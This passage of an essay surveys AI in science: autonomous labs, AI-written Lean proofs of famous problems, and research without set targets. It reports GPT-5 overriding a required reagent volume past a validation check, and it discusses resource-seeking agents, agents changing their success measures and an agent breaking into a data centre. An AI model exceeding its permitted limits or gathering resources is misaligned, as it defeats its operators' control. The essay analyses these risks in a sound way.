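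The corrected paper, now called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, counts a disordered version of a target as a success. By that standard the A-Lab made 36 of 57 targets, which is still impressive for a machine working largely alone. But that standard is easier to meet than the original claim of discovery. The team had treated a compound as new if it was absent from a database of known structures, so every compound the search produced could have passed this test without any of them being new.

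*Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) found the same mistake in a prediction by MatterGen, Microsoft's AI system for designing materials. The "novel" compound was already in the system's training data in disordered form.

### Laboratories directed by language models

A Gaussian process learns only from the numbers people give it, while a language model can also use the chemistry and biology in its training text. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) lists narrow scope and reliance on human-written rules among the weaknesses of earlier self-driving laboratories. Language models could help with both. For example, academic researchers adapted a fairly small language model, Chemma, for chemistry, and it helped them reach a 67% yield in a previously unreported reaction after only 15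 experiments.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tried this on a much larger scale. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected the language model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins with an extract from broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. GPT-5 designed plates of tiny reactions, robots ran them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch.

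In six rounds over six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures. The cheapest one made a test protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe, and produced 27% more protein per liter. The $698 came from another team's published figures, not from a side-by-side test. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the new mixtures on 12 other proteins, they could detect only nine, so other proteins may need separate searches.

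People set the goal, the list of ingredients and the allowed amounts, and a validation program rejected any design that broke the rules. But GPT-5 suggested so many extra ingredients in its notes that the researchers asked it to rank them, then bought the commercially available ones and added them to the list. Several ended up in the best mixtures.

The researchers' own choices also account for a good part of the saving. Bacterial extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the earlier recipe's cost. In the new experiments, the robots added a smaller, fixed amount of each to every reaction. GPT-5 didn't choose these smaller amounts, which produced 40% to 50% of the saving per gram, according to a rough calculation from the published figures. The researchers also improved the extract and changed the DNA partway through.

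| Laboratory | What people set | What software chose | Experiments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robot | Ten variables and a measure of activity | Mixtures | 688 in 8 days | Six times the starting activity |
| A-Lab | Target compounds and types of ingredient | Recipes and temperatures | 353 in 17 days | 36 of 57 targets |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | The goal, allowed amounts and list of ingredients, partly on GPT-5's advice | Mixtures | 29,527 in six months | 40% lower cost per gram |

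### What the loop can't fix by itself

GPT-5 wrote in its early notes that identical reactions were giving very different results. The researchers changed some of the stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and the typical variation fell to 17%, from more than 40% on some early plates. Repeating an experiment can reveal random errors like these, but not an error that affects every repeat in the same way. For example, the A-Lab could have analyzed the same sample repeatedly and found the same wrong structure each time.

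To catch that kind of error, someone has to question the measurement or compare it with a different one. Leeman and colleagues recommend checking whether known materials could explain the X-ray data before claiming a new material. Software can run this check, but only if someone thinks to include it.

A search over a fixed set of experiments can't use variables or procedures that nobody listed. If humidity affects a reaction and nobody records it, a Gaussian process can only treat its effect as noise. In the A-Lab, 11 of the 17 failed targets involved slow reactions. Regrinding the powder and heating it for longer are standard remedies, but the software couldn't choose them. The researchers reground some of the failed samples by hand, heated them to higher temperatures and obtained two more targets.

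Ginkgo's search had a similar complication. The cheapest mixture produced about 3 grams of protein per liter in small tubes but only 0.3 in the plates used for most of the search, probably because less oxygen reached the reactions. GPT-5 could change the ingredients but not the shape of the container. The researchers found the difference by retesting promising mixtures in tubes.

The loop also keeps the same goal whatever it finds. Suppose a mixture gives a poor yield but glows unexpectedly. A chemist might drop the original project to find out why, while a search for higher yields would move away from that mixture. A language model might record the glow, but someone would still have to decide whether it mattered more than the yield.

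Language models can't yet make such decisions reliably. Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026) describes an AI system that proposed hypotheses for cancer research. Some looked statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense until experts added context. Bodhisattwa Prasad Majumder, a scientist at Ai2, argued that current agents are hard to redirect during a long investigation, when a new result may change what researchers want to know.

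Duraisamy (2025), in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, goes further and argues that human judgment must be a permanent part of such systems. He relies partly on Gödel's theorems, which show that formal systems of mathematics can't prove every mathematical truth. This argument seems weak, because people may have similar limits and a self-driving laboratory doesn't learn by proof alone. He also makes a better, practical argument that data are often scarce, simulations are imperfect, and experimental results can be ambiguous. These problems are a reason to keep running experiments, but they don't show that only people can interpret the results, and GPT-5 had already taken over some of the interpretation in Ginkgo's laboratory.

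### Testing is the bottleneck

AI has made scientific ideas much easier to produce, but most of them still need a physical test. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how Gary Peltz of Stanford University searched for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Peltz chose two candidates himself, and DeepMind's Co-Scientist, an AI system that proposes hypotheses, chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. Nobody could have known which list was better without the tests, and liver cells are only a proxy for patients.

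Suppose a laboratory can test 100 ideas a month and one idea in 100 is right. If AI produces ten times as many ideas of the same quality, the laboratory will still find one right idea a month. To help it find more, AI would have to produce better ideas or choose well which ones to test. Smith and colleagues' experience suggests that choosing is difficult. In the first three rounds, they had another language model play the part of a senior scientist and score GPT-5's designs. Some of the best mixtures came from designs with low scores, and results kept improving in two later rounds without scoring.

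OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) identifies iteration as the bottleneck in much of life science and presents automated laboratories as a way to remove it. These laboratories can run more experiments at once, but each round has to wait for the results of the last one, and Ginkgo's reactions generally took 20 hours. Without other delays, six rounds could have taken about a week. They took six months, so better automation could still save a lot of time.

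In other fields, the experiment itself takes most of the time. If a treatment takes two years to show an effect, a laboratory can complete only five rounds in a decade, however quickly it plans each one. Google DeepMind, Ginkgo and Lila Sciences are investing in automated laboratories, though DeepMind acknowledges that these laboratories suit only some fields and are expensive to build. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million into a national network of them.

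A bad test also does more harm when a lab can run more experiments. Stephen Salerno of Washington University in St. Louis, who spoke at Ai2's event, said AI amplifies both good and bad research design. A faster A-Lab with the same X-ray analysis would have misidentified more compounds.

### Does a larger search space make a search open-ended?

Adding ingredients to GPT-5's list gave it more mixtures to try, but the goal and the equipment stayed much the same. A longer list does little by itself to make a search endless. Suppose that each candidate's result is an independent draw from the same bell curve. On average, the best of 1,000 candidates will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. Testing a thousand times as many candidates increases the best result's distance above the mean by only about half. A search that takes cost into account would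 usually stop long before testing every candidate.

Bayesian optimization is already open-ended in one respect. Without a cost or a budget, it will always recommend another experiment, because the expected improvement is above zero for any experiment with an uncertain result. The software is harmless because it can only choose experiments from a list and can't, for example, buy a second robot.

A search can become open-ended if people let the system choose actions that enlarge the search, such as buying equipment, booking more laboratory time or running more copies of the model. If the system isn't penalized for these actions, it has the same reasons to gather resources as the agents in Omohundro's argument. A system that can change its own measure of success can also get around its limits by picking an easier measure.

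Smith and colleagues took a small step in this direction in the fourth round, when they gave GPT-5 a computer and internet access. The validation program still checked every design before it reached the robots, but it failed to stop GPT-5 from overriding the required volume of a base solution to make room for more of the other ingredients, and the reactions exceeded the permitted size. The mistake spoiled one plate out of 480, and the researchers then added a check to prevent it. An agent that could order supplies or hire another laboratory would need similar checks on its spending, and a gap in those could cost much more.

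Asking people to approve every new ingredient takes time, so laboratories will be tempted to let AI systems order supplies. This would make the search larger, but it would still be bounded if the system had a fixed budget, approved suppliers and a measure of success it couldn't change.

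## Mathematics, where a computer can check whether the goal is reached

The A-Lab misidentified compounds because nothing in its loop could check whether the X-ray analysis was right. A computer can check a mathematical proof almost perfectly. In 2026 AI systems solved hundreds of open problems, including some of the most famous, and the people running them organized the work in very different ways.

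### What Lean checks

A formal proof sets out every step in enough detail for a computer to check it against the basic rules of logic. People used to write few of them because the work was slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human labor (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). AI has made formal proofs much faster to write. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its system had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

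A theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that the proof establishes the statement. An author can leave a gap in the proof by typing "sorry", which makes Lean accept any statement for the time being (Abramov, 2025, *The Math Is Haunted*), so anyone checking a finished proof has to make sure no gaps remain. If none do and the kernel works correctly, the theorem holds, even if nobody has read the proof.

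The kernel can't check whether the statement means what people intended. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural-looking Lean version leaves out the word "positive", and since 0 is a natural number in Lean, 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes it false. That mistake is harmless because nobody could prove the false version. A mistake that made the theorem trivially true would be worse. If someone accidentally required n to be both above 2 and below 2, no such n would exist, and the kernel would accept a very short proof.

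Mistakes are harder to find when a statement needs many new definitions. One Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions.

The Riemann hypothesis was safer in this respect because it was stated formally before anyone had a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a project that included writing this statement for Mathlib, Lean's shared library. An AI system that later tried to prove the hypothesis couldn't make the task easier by rewording the statement.

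### Hundreds of problems at about three hours each

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Most results came from a single prompt, as Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and got results on 372 of them, or about 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three results and repaired 14. The three withdrawn papers had a sign error, and none included Lean code.

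By mid-November, Buzzard had counted 290 theorems with Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, so it couldn't have checked it. One paper, for example, claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

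Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, including the failures would raise this to about $1,100 to $11,000 for each of the 372. That is still cheap for solving an open problem, so OpenAI could afford to fail on most of the problems it posed.

The most important result was a proof by OpenAI's model of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI didn't use its standard procedure for this proof, so it probably took far more than three hours. Both hypotheses limit how far the number of primes up to x can differ from its predicted value. The full hypothesis limits the error to roughly x^(1/2), and the October result limits it to roughly x^(7/8). There are about 18 billion trillion primes up to a trillion trillion. The full hypothesis allows an error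 of about a trillion in that count, while the weaker one allows about a billion trillion.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

A month earlier, OpenAI had put far more effort into a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The open question was whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's staff ran the search.

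On September 1, the staff heard a rumor that two of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems had been solved. They set groups of agents to work on all the prize problems still open, along with some easier problems. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that smooth flows never break down, and others tried to prove that they can. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. The staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents over from the other prize problems and gave them the new result. They also used software to combine the groups' best ideas, and switched to a better version of the model when one became available.

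The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents. About 88 hours after starting, they finished a proof that a flow can break down, and another model took 17 more hours to write and check a Lean version. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the text the agents wrote on all the problems would cost $15 million at public prices for an existing OpenAI model. About 43% of that text, or $6.5 million worth, was for Navier–Stokes.

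OpenAI therefore probably spent several times the $1 million prize, which it said it did not intend to claim. People demanded more computing after hearing that others were ahead of them. The agents did not influence how many agents worked on the problem.

### One mathematician and Claude

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis when asked, but had found a smaller new result along the way. Claude offered to write the result up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians, including Levent Alpöge, checked it.

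Alpöge then worked with Claude for months, guiding it repeatedly. In a note quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says he chose a simpler problem in which two quite different ideas could be combined, then found the right way to carry it over to the real one. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for a different number system, using functions that equal zero many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Claude made the decisive suggestion to imitate those repeated zeros with a very long chain of transformations called theta lifts, and it worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

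According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed its human guide's expertise. That is hard to test, because nobody knows what Claude would have found with a different guide or with 10,000 copies of itself.

Alpöge released the proof on November 20 as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it by the four tests that Buzzard had set out a week earlier:

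| Test | How the proof met it |
|---|---|
| Does the statement mean the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the two and found them identical |
| Could a bug in Lean have let a false proof through? | Several independently written checkers accepted it |

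The last test mattered because a serious bug had turned up in Lean's kernel earlier in the year. The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof, which couldn't run any code, so a malicious program hidden among the 17 million lines could not have interfered with them. One checker took less than half an hour, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

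The three efforts compare as follows.

| | October release | Navier–Stokes | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | About 4,000 problems | One problem, after a start on several | One problem |
| Agents | Usually one, with one prompt | About 10,000 in the successful group | Claude, working with one mathematician |
| Time | About 3 hours of computing for an average result | 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean | Months |
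| What people did | Chose the problems | Moved agents between problems and combined their ideas | Chose the setting and guided the work |
| Lean proof | Complete for 42% | Complete | Complete, and certified within a day |

### The thought experiment and the real proof

In an old thought experiment, an AI told to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computers. Claude helped prove the hypothesis without taking over any computers. Present systems can therefore reach even a very hard research goal with limited resources when people choose the direction, supply the computing and decide when to stop.

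But some differences from the thought experiment made trouble less likely. The proof was not Claude's only goal, since Anthropic trains Claude for many kinds of work and Alpöge could redirect it at any time. The proof also turned out to be possible with the computing they had. According to the theory, an agent is under the most pressure to gather resources when it falls short, so Claude's failure in August is a better test than its success in November. After the August failure, Claude wrote up what it had and asked for an expert, as a good junior colleague would. But this is only one case, and Anthropic chose to publicize it.

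OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents are even weaker evidence. They worked in isolation and under monitoring, with a stored copy of the internet, so they would have had few ways to get more computing power even if they had tried.

People also decided when to stop checking, whereas Bostrom's paperclip machine would have kept going. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, put the chance of an error in the proof at "approximately zero". By then, mathematicians had much more to gain from starting to understand the argument than from another month of checks.

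A stronger agent rewarded only for success, with no penalty for the computing it used, might behave very differently. It would have had reason to expect a long search. In July, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they still expected one around 2035. Mowshowitz adds that Claude gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window. An agent that believed such forecasts and cared only about the proof might well have started by gathering resources, even though the proof was only weeks or months away. We can't infer from the successful proof what that agent would do after a month of failure if it found a way into someone else's data center.

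### Yudkowsky's warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who analyzed the thought experiment in 2001, took the real proof as a warning. In remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, he called the Riemann hypothesis the obvious "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. The other famous problems AI had solved might simply have been easy for AI, but people had named this one in advance as a warning sign more often than any other. Sutherland had told a reporter at a 2024 workshop that an AI able to prove it was "not one I'd want to meet", according to Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*.

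Yudkowsky's warning is about what else AI can now do, so it doesn't depend on how Claude behaved. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making better AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Nobody could make a bomb from it yet, but the same production line might soon enrich it further.

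This seems right for the parts of AI research with quick, reliable tests, such as making a program run faster. It is less clear for the rest. Testing a new training method can take a lot of computing, and a higher benchmark score doesn't always mean a better system. It is harder still to test whether a new system is safe. This makes the warning more worrying, because AI might speed up the measurable parts of AI research while progress on safety lags.

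### What a verifier doesn't settle

A proof checker is useful only once someone has posed a problem, and people may pose a problem for reasons other than wanting the answer. Mathematicians value the Navier–Stokes problem mainly for the methods that people develop while working on it. Tao (2026) pointed out a few days before OpenAI's announcement that engineers and weather forecasters already know well how far they can trust their fluid models, and that a proof either way would hardly change what they do. He worried that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. In the terms used for drug trials, the theorem was a proxy for new ideas, and an AI system can now prove the theorem without supplying many new ideas.

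Lean may even add to this problem. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, observed that mathematicians had begun using Lean to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before writing it up in a way others could follow. If credit goes to whoever first gets a proof past the checker, mathematicians can put off explaining their proofs.

Someone also has to choose the concepts. The kernel accepts either of two correct definitions, even if one makes later work far easier. This is part of why experts worry about plans to have AI translate all of mathematics into Lean as quickly as possible. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that a well-coordinated effort could greatly expand mathematical discovery, but a bad one would probably do lasting damage.

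New concepts mattered less than experts had expected in proving the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The proof connected old ideas in ways nobody had noticed, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Two mathematicians whose techniques it used, Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, worked with other number theorists to analyze it, and within two weeks they were making progress. Radziwiłł called the proof's implications "staggering" and said that most consequences of the full hypothesis already followed from it. If so, much of what mathematicians can still gain from the November proof is an explanation of why the full hypothesis is true.

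In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Terence Tao ranks three results from November by how well people have "digested" them. A proof about fluids without viscosity comes first, because its authors have written a version that people can read. Next is a new Navier–Stokes proof, which doesn't use the outside force that OpenAI's version needed. Its strategy is clear, but it still needs a proper write-up. The Riemann proof comes last, since it exists only in Lean. As of late November, nobody could explain it from beginning to end, and Maier reports that this included Alpöge. Alpöge originally gave its length as 250,000 pages as a joke, but the written version runs to about 60,000, according to Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

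AI can help with some of the digestion. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than a 200th of the original length. Shortening a proof suits AI because Lean can confirm that the short version still works. Explaining a proof is harder, and Lean can't check an explanation directly. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page guide written with three AI systems, leaves 13 important steps unproved in ordinary language. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written one, so passing Lean's check did not show that the written argument was right.

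Philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a real proof must be something people can share and learn from. "Empty" is too strong, because thousands of published results assumed the Riemann hypothesis and mathematicians can now rely on them. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that mathematicians wanted more than the answer. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, is more careful in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that have passed Lean, but says he doesn't know they are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

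People can still set limited tasks that aim at understanding. In *An experimental AI-math challenge* (2026), Tao proposed one about a much narrower question in number theory that aims to use AI to improve human understanding instead of replacing it. Someone who knows the field would have to judge how well such a task went.

### Sciences without a proof checker

Few sciences have anything like Lean. The protein-folding contest CASP came close, because laboratories had already measured the answers. A drug trial can give a fairly trustworthy answer, but it takes years and can harm patients.

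When right answers are rare, even a fairly good test can accept mostly wrong ones. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 answers and 10 are right. A perfect checker accepts only those 10. A laboratory test that passes 80% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones accepts 8 right answers and about 50 wrong ones, so about 14% of the accepted answers are right. If the system proposed 10,000 answers of the same quality, the test would accept about 80 right answers and almost 500 wrong ones, and somebody would have to pay for better tests to tell them apart. The share of right answers could fall further if the system learned to produce wrong answers that pass the test.

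It is also unusually easy to limit the means an agent can use in mathematics. The agent can do nearly all the work by reasoning and running programs, so its operators can cut it off from the outside world and still get a proof. An agent doing biology would eventually need patients, as well as chemicals and laboratory time that belong to other people. Its operators couldn't isolate it completely without ending the research, so they would have to rely much more on approvals and spending limits, and on the agent's willingness to respect them.

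## Research without a set target, and the role of accident

Proof checkers, drug trials and automated laboratories need someone to define a good result beforehand. But much of the case for publicly funded science rests on the idea that researchers often make their most useful discoveries when nobody has set them a target.

### The case for leaving scientists alone

Abraham Flexner, the first director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, argued for research without a set target in his 1939 essay *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*. He recalled a conversation with George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, who thought Guglielmo Marconi the most useful scientist in the world because of radio. Flexner replied that Marconi's contribution had been almost inevitable. The real credit, he said, belonged to two scientists who had not been looking for a practical use: James Clerk Maxwell,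 who worked out the theory of electromagnetic waves, and Heinrich Hertz, who detected them.

Vannevar Bush, who had directed US military research during the Second World War, turned the argument into a policy in 1945. In a passage that Yaqub (2016) quotes in *Serendipity*, Bush credited scientific progress to "the free play of free intellects". He added that many important discoveries came from experiments with very different purposes.

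The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave a different reason in 1962. He imagined a group putting together a huge jigsaw puzzle. If one person directed them all, the others would mostly wait for orders. They do better when they can see each other's work, because every piece one person places shows the others where theirs might go. This is an argument against central planning, and it works even if every scientist has a definite target.

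The political scientist Donald Stokes argued in 1997 that understanding and usefulness are separate aims, so a scientist can pursue either or both. Niels Bohr wanted to understand the atom, Thomas Edison wanted products that worked, and Louis Pasteur wanted both. Pasteur's work for the French wine industry helped establish bacteriology. RAS research belongs with Pasteur's, since biologists learned from it how cells grow and it eventually led to a cancer drug.

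### Four kinds of lucky discovery

Yaqub collected 118 stories of lucky discoveries, starting from the papers of the sociologist Robert Merton. He sorted them by whether the researchers had a particular problem in mind and what kind of problem they ended up solving.

| Yaqub's name for it | What the researchers were doing | What they found | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | Working on one problem | The answer to another | Pfizer tested Viagra against chest pain. It worked poorly, but the trials revealed its effect on erections |
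| Mertonian | Working on one problem | Its answer, by an unexpected route | John Cade suspected that uric acid played a part in mania and injected it as a lithium salt. It was the lithium that helped |
| Bushian | Exploring | The answer to an existing problem | Wilhelm Röntgen was repeating another physicist's experiments when he noticed X-rays, which let doctors see inside the body |
| Stephanian | Exploring | The answer to a problem that nobody had posed | Hans Christian Oersted saw an electric current move a compass needle. Others later used the effect in the telegraph |

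Targeted research produced the first two kinds of lucky discovery, so such discoveries are not in themselves an argument for undirected research. Yaqub makes this point, and also warns that he required his stories only to be plausible. The stories can't show how often such luck occurs, because people rarely tell stories about years of free exploration that found nothing.

Working habits also affect who makes accidental discoveries. Biologists had often measured how many bacteria survive ultraviolet light, always keeping the other lighting the same. Two researchers who were less careful about where they left their samples found that daylight changes the result. The physicist Max Delbrück called this the principle of "limited sloppiness".

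Another accident showed that a laboratory was throwing away its cultures too soon. Barry Marshall was trying to grow bacteria from patients' stomachs, but the laboratory discarded plates if nothing had appeared after two days. The bacteria grew only when someone left the plates in the incubator for five days over Easter, and they turned out to be a major cause of ulcers. An automated laboratory with the same two-day rule could have repeated the mistake thousands of times. Its operators could guard against this cheaply by keeping a few plates for longer and deliberately varying conditions such as the light.

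### Funding people instead of projects

In 1980, the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He spent most of the grant on it anyway. Four years later, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice", and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

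Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity*, then look for better evidence by studying the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a US nonprofit that chooses biologists and typically funds them for five years without tying them to a project. Standard grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded particular projects, usually for three to five years, and were hard to renew after a failure.

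Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 HHMI investigators, appointed from 1993 to 1995, with 393 winners of early-career prizes who depended on grants from NIH and elsewhere. To account for the HHMI group already having more highly cited papers, they estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from earlier papers, NIH funding, type of laboratory and personal details such as career stage. They removed four HHMI investigators who had no close match and 45 prize winners who had very little chance of an appointment. They then compared how output changed among the remaining 69 investigators and 348 prize winners, giving more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI group.

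One study's preferred estimate is that a Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appointment raised a scientist's number of papers by 39% and their number of papers among the most cited 1% by 97%. The appointed scientists and the comparison group began to differ only after four or five years, so an early review would not have detected the effect.

HHMI investigators also published 35% more "flops", papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign that the investigators took more risks. But people who publish more papers usually have more flops too, and the most comparable estimates put the rise in total papers at about 25%. The investigators' choice of topics is better evidence of risk-taking, because they moved further from their earlier subjects than the prize winners did.

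HHMI didn't appoint investigators at random, and its committee may have been good at spotting scientists who were about to try something new. The investigators also had more money than the NIH group, and published no more papers per dollar. HHMI gave them expert feedback as well, so the study can't isolate the effect of freedom. The program might also work less well for ordinary scientists, or if it grew so large that there were too few experts to review everyone.

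Patents show that the results of ordinary grants can be useful beyond their original purpose. Li, Azoulay and Sampat found in 2017 that about 10% of NIH grants led directly to a patent, while about 30% produced a paper that a later patent cited. Basic and applied grants were about equally likely to produce such a paper. In related work with Graff Zivin, they found that about half of the patents resulting from NIH funding were for diseases other than the intended one. These figures are rough, since a patent may cite a paper that its inventor didn't need. But a funder that looked only at the intended disease would miss much of what its grants achieved.

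### A search that ignores its goal

Researchers can isolate the effect of a goal more easily on a computer, where they can run the same search with and without one. Lehman and Stanley (2011) did this in *Abandoning Objectives* with small neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. An ordinary evolutionary search scores each network by how close its robot finishes to the exit, then makes altered copies of the best networks. Their alternative, novelty search, rewards a network when its robot finishes somewhere new.

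The program compares a robot's final position with those of the current robots and an archive of earlier ones that were unusual in their time. The robot's score is its average distance from the k nearest positions:

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ)/k.

If k is 3, a robot in a crowded dead end, with neighbors 1, 2 and 3 units away, scores 2. A robot in an unexplored corridor, with neighbors 20, 25 and 30 units away, scores 25, even if it is farther from the exit. The program adds sufficiently novel robots to the archive, breeds from the highest scorers and repeats this until a robot reaches the exit or the attempts run out.

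The hard maze was deceptive because its dead ends led close to the exit and a successful robot had to move away from the exit first. The table gives the number of runs that solved each maze.

| Maze | Novelty search | Search for the exit | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not reported |

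With the outer walls removed, robots could earn high scores by wandering off into empty space. Scientific research has a similar problem, since a chemist can make new mixtures forever without finding a useful one.

Lehman and Stanley also had to decide what counted as new, and they chose the robot's final position, which suits a maze. When they described each robot only by its distance from the exit, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. The program ignored the target only when choosing which robots to copy, and still used it to decide when to stop. The search had a limit of 250,000 attempts.

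### Do ambitious goals hide the way to reach them?

In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley argue from such experiments that the more ambitious the goal, the less a searcher learns from measuring how close each attempt comes to it, because the steps needed to reach the goal may look nothing like it.

One of Stanley's examples is Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures by choosing the ones they like from a set of variations. One line of pictures led to a skull. Stanley then had a computer try to evolve the same skull by rewarding pictures that looked more like it, but the results were typically terrible after 30,000 generations. The pictures that had led to the skull didn't look like skulls, and people had kept them for other reasons.

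This comparison is a little unfair, because Stanley chose the skull after people had found it. If he had asked them to breed a skull from the start, they might have failed too. Free exploration can produce many surprising things without being a good way to get a particular one.

Targeted projects such as Apollo and the Human Genome Project also reached very ambitious goals. Their planners could use theories to work out which steps to take, while the maze program had only its distance from the exit to guide it. Similarly, a person with a map of the maze would walk away from the exit to get around a wall.

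The proof of the Riemann hypothesis relied on ideas that other mathematicians had developed for other purposes, though it seems a stronger counterexample because Alpöge and Claude deliberately pursued one of the most ambitious goals in mathematics. Similarly, the gene-editing method in the sickle cell treatment grew out of research on odd, repeated stretches of DNA in microbes, which nobody had started in order to treat a blood disease.

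Lehman and Stanley's claim therefore seems right about fields where nobody knows which steps are missing, such as cancer research in 1971, but it is too strong as a rule about all ambitious goals. Once other people have worked out the missing steps, even for unrelated reasons, a targeted project may be the fastest way to combine them.

### Does superhuman AI have to be open-ended?

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that AI will need this kind of exploration to go far beyond human knowledge. They reason that people have built up science and technology by continually inventing new things, while a model trained on a fixed dataset will eventually stop surprising an observer who has learned its patterns.

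In their definition, an observer watches a system produce a series of artifacts, such as designs or theorems. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts, and let E denote the expected value. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

- **Novelty:** for every t and every T after t, there is a still later artifact T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. If the observer stopped learning now, something even more surprising would always come later.
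- **Learnability:** whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the series always makes the rest easier to predict.

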